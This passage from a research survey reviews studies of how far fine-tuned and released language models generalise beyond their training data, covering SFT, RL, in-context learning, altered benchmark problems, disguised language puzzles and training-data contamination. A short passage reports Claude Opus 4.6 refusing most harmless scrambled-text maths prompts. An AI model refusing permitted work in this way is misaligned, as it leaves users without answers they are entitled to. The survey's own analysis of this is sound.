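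Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of learning from the seeds. In SFT, the model imitated solutions that included both reasoning and Python code. In RL, it wrote its own programs and was rewarded only when a program passed every test. In ICL, the prompt contained one seed with its solution, and the model then tried to solve the test problem paired with that seed.

The methods memorise at different speeds, which makes a direct comparison misleading. If one model can solve 90% of its training problems and another only 50%, the first may do better on new stories only because it has more solutions to transfer. The researchers therefore saved each model at intervals during training and compared versions with the same pass rate on the seeds, using that rate as a measure of recall. SFT took 1,900 training steps to reach a recall of about 0.7, while RL took 220. ICL involves no training, so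 its recall can't be adjusted this way.

| Method | Same problem | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SFT | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| SFT on the model's own solutions | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| RL | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ICL | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

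After SFT, the model did no better on the new stories than before training, although the programs it had learned would have solved them. The researchers had GPT-5.2 sort the failed attempts by cause. On the seeds, SFT reduced attempts that used an unsuitable algorithm from 116 to 62, and RL reduced them to 44. On the new stories, they fell only from 177 to 172 after SFT, but to 125 after RL. SFT had apparently taught the model to associate each algorithm more with a story than with the structure of the task.

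RL's advantage on the far levels seems to have a different source. Scores there may depend mainly on whose solutions the model learns from. When the model imitated its own correct solutions, it did almost as well as the RL model on the same-family and unrelated problems, but no better than ordinary SFT in the new language. Imitating another model, GPT-OSS-20B, worked worst. At a recall of 0.60, the resulting model scored 0.28 in the new language and only 0.14 on unrelated problems.

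Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SFT's weakness in C++ to the model imitating Python. After ordinary SFT, 17.6% of the model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after RL. Imitating Python can't be the main reason for the gap, however, because the model trained on its own solutions did just as badly in C++, even though only 6.8% of its programs failed to compile.

In-context learning (ICL) did well on the nearest problems, but its performance fell sharply as distance increased. When the prompt included the maze and its solution, the model could usually adapt the solution to the railway. With a seed from the same family or an unrelated one, it did worse than with no example. Adding pseudocode and a note that the two problems had the same logic raised the pass rate on new stories to 0.80, but with similar help the pass rate on the far levels stayed around 0.10.

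This comparison favours ICL on the near levels because the researchers chose the right seed for each test problem, while the fine-tuned models had to identify which of the 64 seeds was relevant. When a language model read all 64 seeds and chose one, it chose the right one for every new story, and the pass rate stayed at 0.64. A search by text similarity found the right seed only 47.5% of the time, and the pass rate fell to 0.44.

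With only 64 problems at each level, small differences are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 seeds. RL again beat SFT in the new language and, by a smaller margin, on new stories, but all methods scored similarly on the far levels. RL's advantage is therefore better established near the training problems than far from them.

When the researchers added hints about the algorithm during RL, the model learned faster but generalised less well to same-family problems. It reached a recall of 0.6 in 60 to 70 steps instead of 170, but its pass rate on those problems was 0.22 or 0.23, depending on the type of hint, against 0.33 without hints. Its performance in the new language and on new stories was about the same with or without hints.

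### Larger problems, combined skills and new methods

*The Generalization Spectrum* keeps the solution the same for the first three levels, then changes it in ways that are hard to specify. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled this change more directly in *OMEGA*. They wrote 40 templates for generating mathematics problems by program, then divided the problems in three ways, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. For each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 1,000 problems.

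In the exploratory split, the test problems require the same method as the training problems, but on larger or more complex cases. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon might be tested on a 12-sided figure. Training on the two easiest levels often helped at the next level up. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels, and the model scored 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose 31 points at the trained levels and 8 points above them. On greatest common factors, accuracy at the fifth level was 3% whether training stopped at level two or level four.

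The compositional split requires two skills that the model has practised only separately. One pair consists of finding the greatest common factor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test then asks for the greatest common factor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x³ − 1)(x² + 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² − 4)(x² + 1)

for which the answer is x² + 1. Training usually improved the separate skills, but scores on the combined problems typically rose by less than 6 points. In further tests, Sun and colleagues found gains of 7.5 to 15 points for some closely related pairs of skills, which shrank or disappeared when they replaced one skill with a less related one.

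Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether the model can combine skills, because it had not mastered the individual skills. Its accuracy on one pattern-matching skill rose only from 6% to 16%. The polygon-rotation skill is a fairer test, because accuracy on it rose from 13% to 69%.

In the transformative split, the problems look familiar but the practised method no longer works well. A model might learn to solve cubic equations by trying fractions suggested by the coefficients, and then face

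x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

which has no fractional solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵ and gives x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196. After RL, accuracy on such problems was often 0%. The one setting with a clear gain, of 10 points, contained some easy cases that the old method could still solve.

A model can fail these problems even if it has learned the practised rule, because the rule doesn't suit them. It may even fail because it learned the rule too well. On matrix rank, RL raised accuracy on ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that needed a different approach. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by late-2026 standards, so its low scores reflect what training on 1,000 problems added to it, not the limits of language models.

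### When the test set is too close to the training set

Most published gains from RL come from benchmarks with a standard training set and a test set of similar questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model would gain by training on the test questions themselves. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test

where P_test is the accuracy on the test questions of a model trained on those same questions, and P_train is the accuracy of a model trained on the ordinary training set. If the first model scores 80% and the second 60%, the gap is 25%.

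The table gives their RL results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM8K), a larger compilation called DeepScaler, and HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions.

| Benchmark | Untrained | RL on training set | RL on test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
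| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are weak tests of generalisation. If training on the test questions themselves gives no advantage, a model can learn almost everything the test requires from the training set. A high score then doesn't show whether the model has learned a general method or the patterns common to both sets.

The small gap could also mean that RL did not memorise the test questions. After training on the MATH test set, the 7-billion-parameter model still got about a quarter of it wrong. Training on only a tenth of the ordinary training set gave a score of 73.6%, almost as high as training on the whole set. RL may mostly have helped the model to use what it already knew, which would raise scores equally whichever questions it was trained on. In either case, the test set measures performance close to the training data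 and can't show how far beyond that data the improvement extends.

SFT damaged the model's ability on MATH in both conditions. Even when trained on the test questions, the model scored 64.2%, below the 68.8% it scored before SFT. The 34.6% gap for SFT is therefore little evidence about generalisation, although it appears to show that MATH is a demanding test of SFT.

Chen and colleagues grouped 44,785 problems by text embedding, trained models with RL on 2,000 problems from the centre of one group, and tested them on five sets of problems at increasing distances from the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set, then 6.5, 5 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 points on the farthest. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same trend, from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each test set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points amounts to two problems.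 The steady decline is therefore more convincing than the final loss. Because the distances are between embeddings, we can't tell from the decline which differences between the problems mattered.

Models with similar average scores can also differ at individual difficulty levels. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH. Their average accuracies across all levels were nearly equal, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But the model trained on the easiest level beat the average of the other four by 2.6 points on that level, and the model trained on the hardest level did so by 9.1 points on its own. Part of each lead probably reflects memorisation, because each model was tested at its own level on the problems it had trained on. Still, training on hard problems carried over to easy ones better than the reverse, much as training on large grids did in Nishat and colleagues'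 experiments.

### The effect of stopping early

SFT performed poorly in several of these experiments, which fits a common view that SFT memorises while RL generalises. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that some of the evidence for this view comes from stopping SFT too soon.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with no instruction tuning, on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. The solutions included long passages of reasoning, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model's mathematics scores had risen substantially, but its scores in other areas had risen little or fallen. Earlier studies that stopped training at about that point had found the same pattern.

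The researchers then continued training to eight passes. Scores on coding, science and instruction-following tests typically fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they started.

| Test | Before training | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8% | 95.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 68.9% |

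Early in training, the model's answers became much longer as it tried one unproductive approach after another. Later they became shorter and more accurate, and the correct ones contained more checking. The model seems to have imitated the form of long reasoning before it learned to use such reasoning effectively.

When the amount of training was limited, repeating examples helped more than using a larger set. With the same number of steps and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, against 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. But scores eventually fell in most areas, including mathematics, when training ran for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

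Recovery also depended on the data and the model. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and the score later recovered little or not at all. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing from the good data, even after eight passes. The good data also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

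These results don't contradict *The Generalization Spectrum*, because the two studies trained models very differently. That paper used 64 seeds and batches of 64, so its 1,900 steps amount to about 1,900 passes over a tiny dataset. Stopping early still can't explain its low scores on far problems, because SFT scored 0.19 on same-family problems after 100 steps and 0.18 after 1,900, with no sign of a recovery.

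Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL using the same model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, since the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL is sensitive to its setup.

### Transfer between subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gains from RL carry over to other subjects by comparing 18 openly available RL models with the versions their developers started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used for RL and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other subjects, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in the subjects used for their RL. The models also differed in training data, method and starting point, so these figures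 can't isolate the effect of RL.

In a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in coding, and in subjects that require more factual knowledge. Training on mathematics also improved coding but lowered scores on questions about law, medicine and finance. Training on the knowledge-based problems improved mathematics scores but lowered scores on the knowledge-based tests. Whether two tasks share a subject is therefore a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other, since two medical or two legal tasks may have less in common than a mathematics problem and a coding problem.

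Longer RL training widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects, whereas longer SFT eventually improved performance on both in Ren and colleagues' main experiment. Model size may explain some of this difference, since their 1.7-billion-parameter model also barely improved. But among the released models, greater size increased gains on the training subjects more than on other subjects.

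Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of why the direction of transfer varies. In their simplified model, answering a problem x has two stages: choosing a strategy z, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and carrying it out. A fixed list of numbers φ(x), the problem's features, determines how likely the model is to choose each strategy. The overlap between a new problem x′ and a training problem xᵢ is

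c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′) · φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

They prove that RL changes the probability of each strategy on the new problem according to

π_after(z|x′) ∝ π_before(z|x′) × Πᵢ [π_after(z|xᵢ) / π_before(z|xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

Suppose a model is trained on one problem and tested on a new one, and initially chooses algebra and exhaustive search equally often on both. RL then raises algebra to 90% on the training problem, or odds of 9 to 1. If the overlap is 0.5, the odds on the new problem become 9^0.5 = 3 to 1, so the model chooses algebra 75% of the time. If the overlap is 0, it still chooses algebra 50% of the time on the new problem.

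The overlap determines how much of the preference transfers, and the new problem determines whether this helps. The chance of choosing a suitable strategy rises from 50% to 75% if algebra solves the problem, but falls to 25% if only exhaustive search works. This would explain results such as the one on matrix rank, where a problem that looked familiar triggered the wrong method.

The theory also predicts a difference between RL and SFT. If several strategies solve a training problem, RL can reinforce all of them, and a small penalty for departing from the original model keeps them in the same proportions as before. SFT reinforces only the strategy in the demonstration. It should therefore do more damage when the demonstrations come from a model that tends to use different strategies, which fits the poor results of imitating GPT-OSS-20B.

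The proof assumes that training doesn't change the features and that the training problems' features don't overlap, although Cheng and colleagues say the analysis extends to features that are only linearly independent. In a real network, training does change the features. Also, no one can tell from the wording of two problems how much their features overlap, so the theorem is easier to use for explaining a result than for predicting one.

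After RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B moved in opposite directions on many other tasks. SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen3 model lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics, but raised Qwen3-14B-Base's scores on some. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but its size may partly reflect early stopping, because SFT lasted only one and a half passes through the training data.

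### Distance from pretraining

These studies all measure distance from the fine-tuning examples. Zhang and colleagues can show exactly what the railway problem shares with the maze, but not whether either was new to Qwen3. The seed problems come from public contest collections, and before fine-tuning the model could already solve about a quarter of them on a typical attempt.

The same step away from the fine-tuning data can affect models very differently. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama. Before training, its pass rate on the seeds was 0.18 in Python and 0.02 in C++. At a recall of about 0.5, its C++ pass rate after RL was 0.13, compared with 0.49 for the Qwen3 model at the same recall. The Llama-based model scored 0.57 in C++ when the prompt included the Python solution, so it could evidently write the language, but RL on Python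 had done little to bring out that ability.

Pretraining can also make success on a distant test look more impressive than it is. Ren and colleagues' model gained 19 points on the science test after SFT on mathematics problems, but it can't have learned much of the necessary chemistry or biology from them. It must have learned most of that earlier, and SFT improved how it used the knowledge.

Failures close to the fine-tuning data are easier to interpret. With the matching seed in its prompt, Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning solved 63% of the new stories on which SFT brought no improvement. These stories were therefore not beyond the model's ability, whatever its pretraining data contained.

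## Released models tested on altered versions of known problems

Developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data, so outside researchers can't hold part of it out or measure how far a question lies from it. They can instead take a problem the model has probably seen, change one aspect, and compare the model's scores on the two versions. The score should drop if the model memorised the original answer or relied on a shortcut tied to the detail that changed, and should stay about the same if it works the answer out.

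If a model can work out 70% of the problems on a test and has memorised the answers to half of the rest, it will score 85% on the originals and 70% on altered versions with new answers. The 15-point gap measures what memorisation added. But a gap can also arise because the altered problems are harder, or because they have more than one defensible answer and the researcher accepts only one. Testing people who know neither version helps to show whether the two are equally difficult. Most models generate text partly at random, so researchers need many questions, or many attempts at each question, to tell a real gap from luck.

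Equal scores on the original and altered problems aren't conclusive either. The change may leave the shortcut intact, or the altered version may also be in the training data.

### Names, numbers and irrelevant clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple made 100 templates from GSM8K problems so that a program could fill in new names and numbers. A template for the problem about Janet's eggs could produce one about Omar, who gets 23 eggs a day. The researchers reported that models' scores varied between versions of the same question and fell when the numbers changed. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as Barman and colleagues' test with 13-digit quantities showed, so such a drop is informative only if the numbers stay about the same size.

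The largest drops, of up to 65%, came from adding a clause that contained a number but was meant to be irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, scored 94.9% without such clauses and 63.0% with them. The researchers took this as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, and people still cite the result as evidence for that view.

A rerun in March 2026 checked whether the added clauses were irrelevant. Apple had not released its problems with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. The rerun tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study came out. With all the clauses included, the drop in accuracy closely matched the original one.

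GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. It rejected a clause about a review that had turned three of a basketball player's three-pointers into two-pointers, which might well lead a careful reader to subtract three points from the total. It accepted a clause saying that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't affect the number of children. Only 117 of the 945 questions passed this audit. On those, scores fell by at most 2 percentage points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. This was also true of GPT-4o, so progress in the models can't explain the difference.

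The audit was not very reliable. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while a second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36%, and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the drop disappeared in the rerun with either auditor's labels. With 117 questions and a score near 95%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points, so the rerun could have missed a small effect but not one of 30 points.

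A more serious weakness is that both auditors were language models. If such models tend to treat certain irrelevant details as relevant, an auditor with the same tendency will reject the clauses that mislead other models. A human audit would avoid this problem. Still, the rejected clause about the basketball player is clearly ambiguous, and a test with many such clauses penalises a reasonable reading of the question. The fall from 94.9% to 63.0% is therefore poor evidence about whether GPT-4o could reason.

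### One short problem with different numbers

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, note that strong models handled the changed names and numbers in *GSM-Symbolic* fairly well, but found much larger effects with a simpler problem. It says that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, then asks how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions with different values of N and M, none above 7, so the reasoning and the difficulty of the arithmetic hardly changed.

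Each model attempted each version at least 30 times. In 60 attempts per version, GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. Its average across versions and prompts was 48%, which on its own would suggest that it got every version right about half the time. Claude 3 Opus averaged 51% and GPT-4o 59%, and all the other conventional models in the comparison averaged below 40%.

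Repeated attempts are essential because a researcher who asked each version only once might have seen GPT-4 get two out of four right, and could not have told whether the numbers mattered. Even with 30 attempts, an observed rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, but a difference between nearly 0% and nearly 100% is far too large to be chance.

Nezhurina and colleagues also gave the models control questions with the same opening. "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" requires understanding the family relationships but no arithmetic. "How many siblings does Alice have?" requires adding N and M. "How many girls are there in total?" has the same answer as the original question, M + 1. Models that had failed almost completely on the original did well on these, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, follow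 the family relationships and add, but failed to combine these abilities on the original question.

Models trained to reason at length did better, but not uniformly. The table compares some of them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on a version of the Alice problem about male and female friends, with an extra statement to remove any ambiguity.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
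|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

A score of 0.3% from a model that solves competition problems suggests that the model made the same mistake nearly every time. Wrong answers to the difficult versions of the original problem also clustered on particular numbers, so taking the most common of many answers would not have helped.

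The scores of two other reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, varied much less between versions and averaged above 70% on this problem and two harder ones. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe current models. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their problems lack variety. We can't tell how common the weaknesses revealed by a handful of family and friendship puzzles are.

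Publication may also have weakened this test. The Alice problem appeared online in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June, solved nearly all versions of it. The model also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on an unpublished variant that included both children. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem was in Claude's training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original to show that such training could produce this pattern. Llama's score rose from almost zero to almost 100% on most versions, but it still did poorly on the variant with both children.

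The experiment shows that leakage is a possible explanation, but the dates make it less likely, since a month leaves little time for a new problem to reach a model's training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may instead have been better at the original problem than its predecessors but still had trouble with the variant.

### Changes that make the known method fail

A model that has memorised a method rather than an answer can pass a test that changes only names and numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore distinguishes simple perturbations, which leave the original method usable, from hard ones, which make that method fail. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), *MATH-Perturb* applies both kinds to problems from the most difficult level of MATH.

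For example, suppose the original problem is to find the smallest value of x² − 6x + 14. Completing the square gives (x − 3)² + 5, so the answer is 5. A simple perturbation might replace the expression with x² − 8x + 20, which the same method reduces to (x − 4)² + 4, for an answer of 4. A hard perturbation might keep the original expression but require x to be at least 5. Completing the square still gives a minimum of 5, but it occurs at x = 3, which the new condition excludes. The correct answer is 9, at x = 5.

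The hard version requires an extra step, so a lower score on it could mean that the model relied on a memorised method or just that the problem is harder. Both papers acknowledge that hard perturbations demand more of the solver. Sun and colleagues' results with fine-tuned models have the same ambiguity, because the problems that a practised method failed on also required a less obvious one.

The wrong answers can help to separate the two explanations. If a model answers 5 to the hard version, it has probably applied the old method without checking the condition. If its wrong answers vary, it may have taken the change into account and then made a mistake. It would also help to test the model on the original problem and on an unfamiliar problem as hard as the altered version. If it does well on the unfamiliar problem, difficulty can't explain its failure on the altered one.

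### The same problem in scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled only the text of problems, to avoid changing the difficulty of the mathematics. They applied 13 reversible transformations to questions from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for school students. One transformation would turn "push the cart" into "cart the push", and another would turn it into "hsup eht trac". Others mixed two problems word by word, wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle, or replaced words with invented labels. The prompt explained each transformation so the model didn't have to work it out, except for one that only inserted "not not" before some words.

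GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The average drop for the five open-weight models was as high as 54%. In one transformation, the text ran left to right in the first row, right to left in the second, and so on. Gemini scored 99% on the AIME 2024 problems in this form, and Qwen3-30B scored 16%. When the text ran down and up columns instead, Gemini's score fell to 65% and Qwen3-30B's to about 1%.

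Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, but this was because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get round its restrictions. The refusals aren't evidence that the model can't do the mathematics, though they still leave the user without an answer and may mean that its safety training failed to generalise properly.

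The results for open-weight models should also be interpreted with caution. A model has to restore the text before it can solve the problem, and rearranging individual letters is awkward for models because they read text in tokens that often contain several letters. The transformations may therefore be much harder for a model than for a person, who could easily restore the text with pen and paper. The researchers also capped answers at about 32,000 tokens and counted any that reached the limit as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model got nothing right on the rectangle task, but it used 27,000 tokens on average, so some of its attempts probably reached the limit.

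Asking the models only to restore the text would have shown how much of the drop came from decoding. Golikov and colleagues instead removed the decoding step, giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. The open-weight models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as the number of earlier problems rose. Part of their weakness therefore seems to come from interference by their own earlier work, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments with nested arithmetic.

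### Puzzles in disguised languages

In a linguistics olympiad, contestants get a few sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and must work out its rules and apply them to new sentences. A language model may already know the language. GPT-5 can translate Welsh, for example, so a Welsh puzzle wouldn't show whether it can work out unfamiliar rules.

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the languages in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad by removing their names and changing their spelling. The changes had to preserve whatever the solver needed to notice. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, so "ev" (house) becomes "evsiz" (without a house). Replacing e and i with o and u throughout gives "ov" and "ovsuz", which preserves the pattern, but swapping only e with a gives "av" and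 "avsiz", where the ending no longer matches the vowel before it. Specialists therefore wrote separate rules for every problem, and two olympiad medallists checked a sample.

The best models got about 59% of the original questions right. On the disguised ones, GPT-5 had the highest score, 48%, with 81% on the easiest level and 31% on the hardest. Each problem had up to six disguises, and GPT-5 scored 29% when Khouja and colleagues counted only its worst result across the versions of each question. A model that makes occasional random errors will score lower on this measure than on its average across versions.

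Some of the advantage on the originals came from prior knowledge of the language. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but only 2% of the disguised ones. Scores also dropped especially far for widely spoken languages, by an average of 59 percentage points across the models on a Japanese problem and on a Finnish one.

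But altered spelling might make a puzzle harder even for someone who doesn't know the language. To check, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people one problem each, with either the original or altered spelling. The problems were relatively easy and came from languages the participants were unlikely to know, such as Kabyle and Warlpiri.

| Solvers | Original | Disguised | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
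| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 5.7 |
| Average of all models | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.8 |

On these six problems, people's scores dropped a little under half as much as the models' scores. The reasoning models lost only 5.8 points, about as much as people did, so their results here show no sign of an extra loss from prior knowledge. The human figure is uncertain because only about half the participants scored above chance, and the drop was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.041) but narrowly missed the usual threshold in another (p = 0.059). The comparison is also weak evidence about problems in Japanese or Finnish, where the models had far more prior knowledge to lose.

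Khouja and colleagues also checked whether the models remembered the problems themselves, using five problems from the 2025 olympiad that had not yet been published online.

| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 10% | 8% |

Disguising the languages lowered scores even though the models could not have memorised these answers, so memory of specific problems can't explain the whole effect. With only five problems, the size of each drop is uncertain. Khouja and colleagues did not run this check on GPT-5.

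More recent models are much better at such puzzles. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada et al., 2026) tested them on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which had not yet appeared anywhere. Members of the official jury marked a selection of the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, which was above the gold-medal threshold of 70 and would have placed it fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

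Sánchez and colleagues then removed the languages' names and background information from the prompts for seven models. Average scores fell, but not significantly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 16.2 to a gain of 3.9, so a moderate effect is still possible. Yélî Dnye was the only language with a significant drop across models, and its name was a clue to the puzzle, because "dnye" means "language" and one question required that word.

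This is a weaker disguise than Khouja and colleagues used, because the words kept their normal spelling. But the five languages appear little on the web, and models' knowledge of them predicted puzzle performance poorly. In a multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 4.8 picked out real words from these languages 52.5% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Claude did considerably better on the puzzles.

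The jury also marked explanations. In its early answers on the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini wrongly explained how colour words are formed, then switched to the right explanation when asked about it directly. The jurors found that people tended to build one analysis for the whole problem, while models reasoned from one question to the next. This difference may partly reflect the procedure, because the researchers asked for a separate explanation with each task. Even so, the models missed some broad patterns that human contestants found.

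### Newly generated rules

Changing an existing problem always leaves some uncertainty about how much of it was in the model's training data. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) avoided this by generating random logical rules. The rules are very unlikely to appear in any training data, but the operations within them are familiar, so relative to pretraining, the problems are new combinations of known parts.

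Each rule turns a row of zeros and ones into a single output. The row contains a series of switches, a₁, a₂ and so on, and 12 other bits, v₁ to v₁₂. Each term of the rule joins one switch to three of the other bits and equals 1 only if all four are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the first g terms and 32 example rows with their outputs, and has to find the three bits in the next term. In these rows the next switch is always on and all later ones are off, so the output is

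y = a₁M₁(v) ⊕ … ⊕ a_gM_g(v) ⊕ M_{g+1}(v)

where Mⱼ(v) is the product of the three bits in term j, and ⊕ adds zeros and ones but turns 1 + 1 into 0.

A smaller version, with two bits per term, shows how to solve it. Suppose the known first term is a₁v₁v₂, and one row has a₁, v₁, v₂ and v₄ equal to 1, v₃ equal to 0, and an output of 0. The known term equals 1, so the unknown term must also equal 1 to cancel it, and therefore can't contain v₃. Further rows rule out other bits until only one combination fits.

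To confirm that the task had no easy shortcut, Koplow and colleagues simulated solvers that used only the example rows, only the earlier terms, or only part of the information. None could solve the task once there were 31 or more earlier terms, while a solver with all the information did well throughout. The table shows how often two models found the next term, with and without the ability to run code. A random guess among the 220 possible answers would be right less than 0.5% of the time.

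| Earlier terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's requests at the greatest depth failed because of server errors, and the table leaves them out.

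Koplow and colleagues describe the fall without code as a collapse in out-of-distribution reasoning, but a model that used the right method could show much the same decline because of calculation errors. Longer problems require more calculation, although the number of examples needed to identify the next term stays about the same. About half the switches are on in a typical row, so a model that checks all 32 rows has to evaluate about 240 terms when there are 15 earlier ones, 2,000 when there are 127, and 4,100 when there are 255. If it made one mistake in every thousand evaluations, it would finish without error 79%, 13% and 2% of the time, respectively.

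The results with code support this reading, because a model has to understand the procedure to write a program for it. In a further experiment, two smaller Qwen3 models solved a problem with 31 earlier terms by running code. The researchers then gave them the next problem, left the successful program in the prompt, and switched off code execution. Neither model could carry out the method reliably by itself, and both had accuracy below 1% even after three chances to revise their answers.

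Letting the model run code also changes what the test measures. The model then has to recognise a kind of logical problem and write a short program to solve it, rather than apply a new rule hundreds or thousands of times itself. That task may be much closer to its training data than the random rule is.

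## Searching the training data for near-copies of test questions

A model's training data may contain a test question in different words, even if it doesn't contain the exact wording. For example, a model trained on the command "shove the trolley" has already seen much the same problem as "push the cart". Such a training example is called a semantic duplicate of the test item, and its presence in the training data is called soft contamination. Outside researchers can't search the training data of most commercial models, which is one reason they alter known problems instead. But a few developers publish all their training data.

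Developers try to remove test questions from training data, but nearly always by matching text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) surveyed the filters that developers describe in their model releases in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Most look for n-grams of 10 to 20 words that a training document shares with a test item. The researchers then applied such filters to semantic duplicates they had found. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the duplicates of competition programming problems. All the filters together caught 10.9% of these and 0.6% of the duplicates of simpler programming tasks.

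### The search through Olmo 3's data

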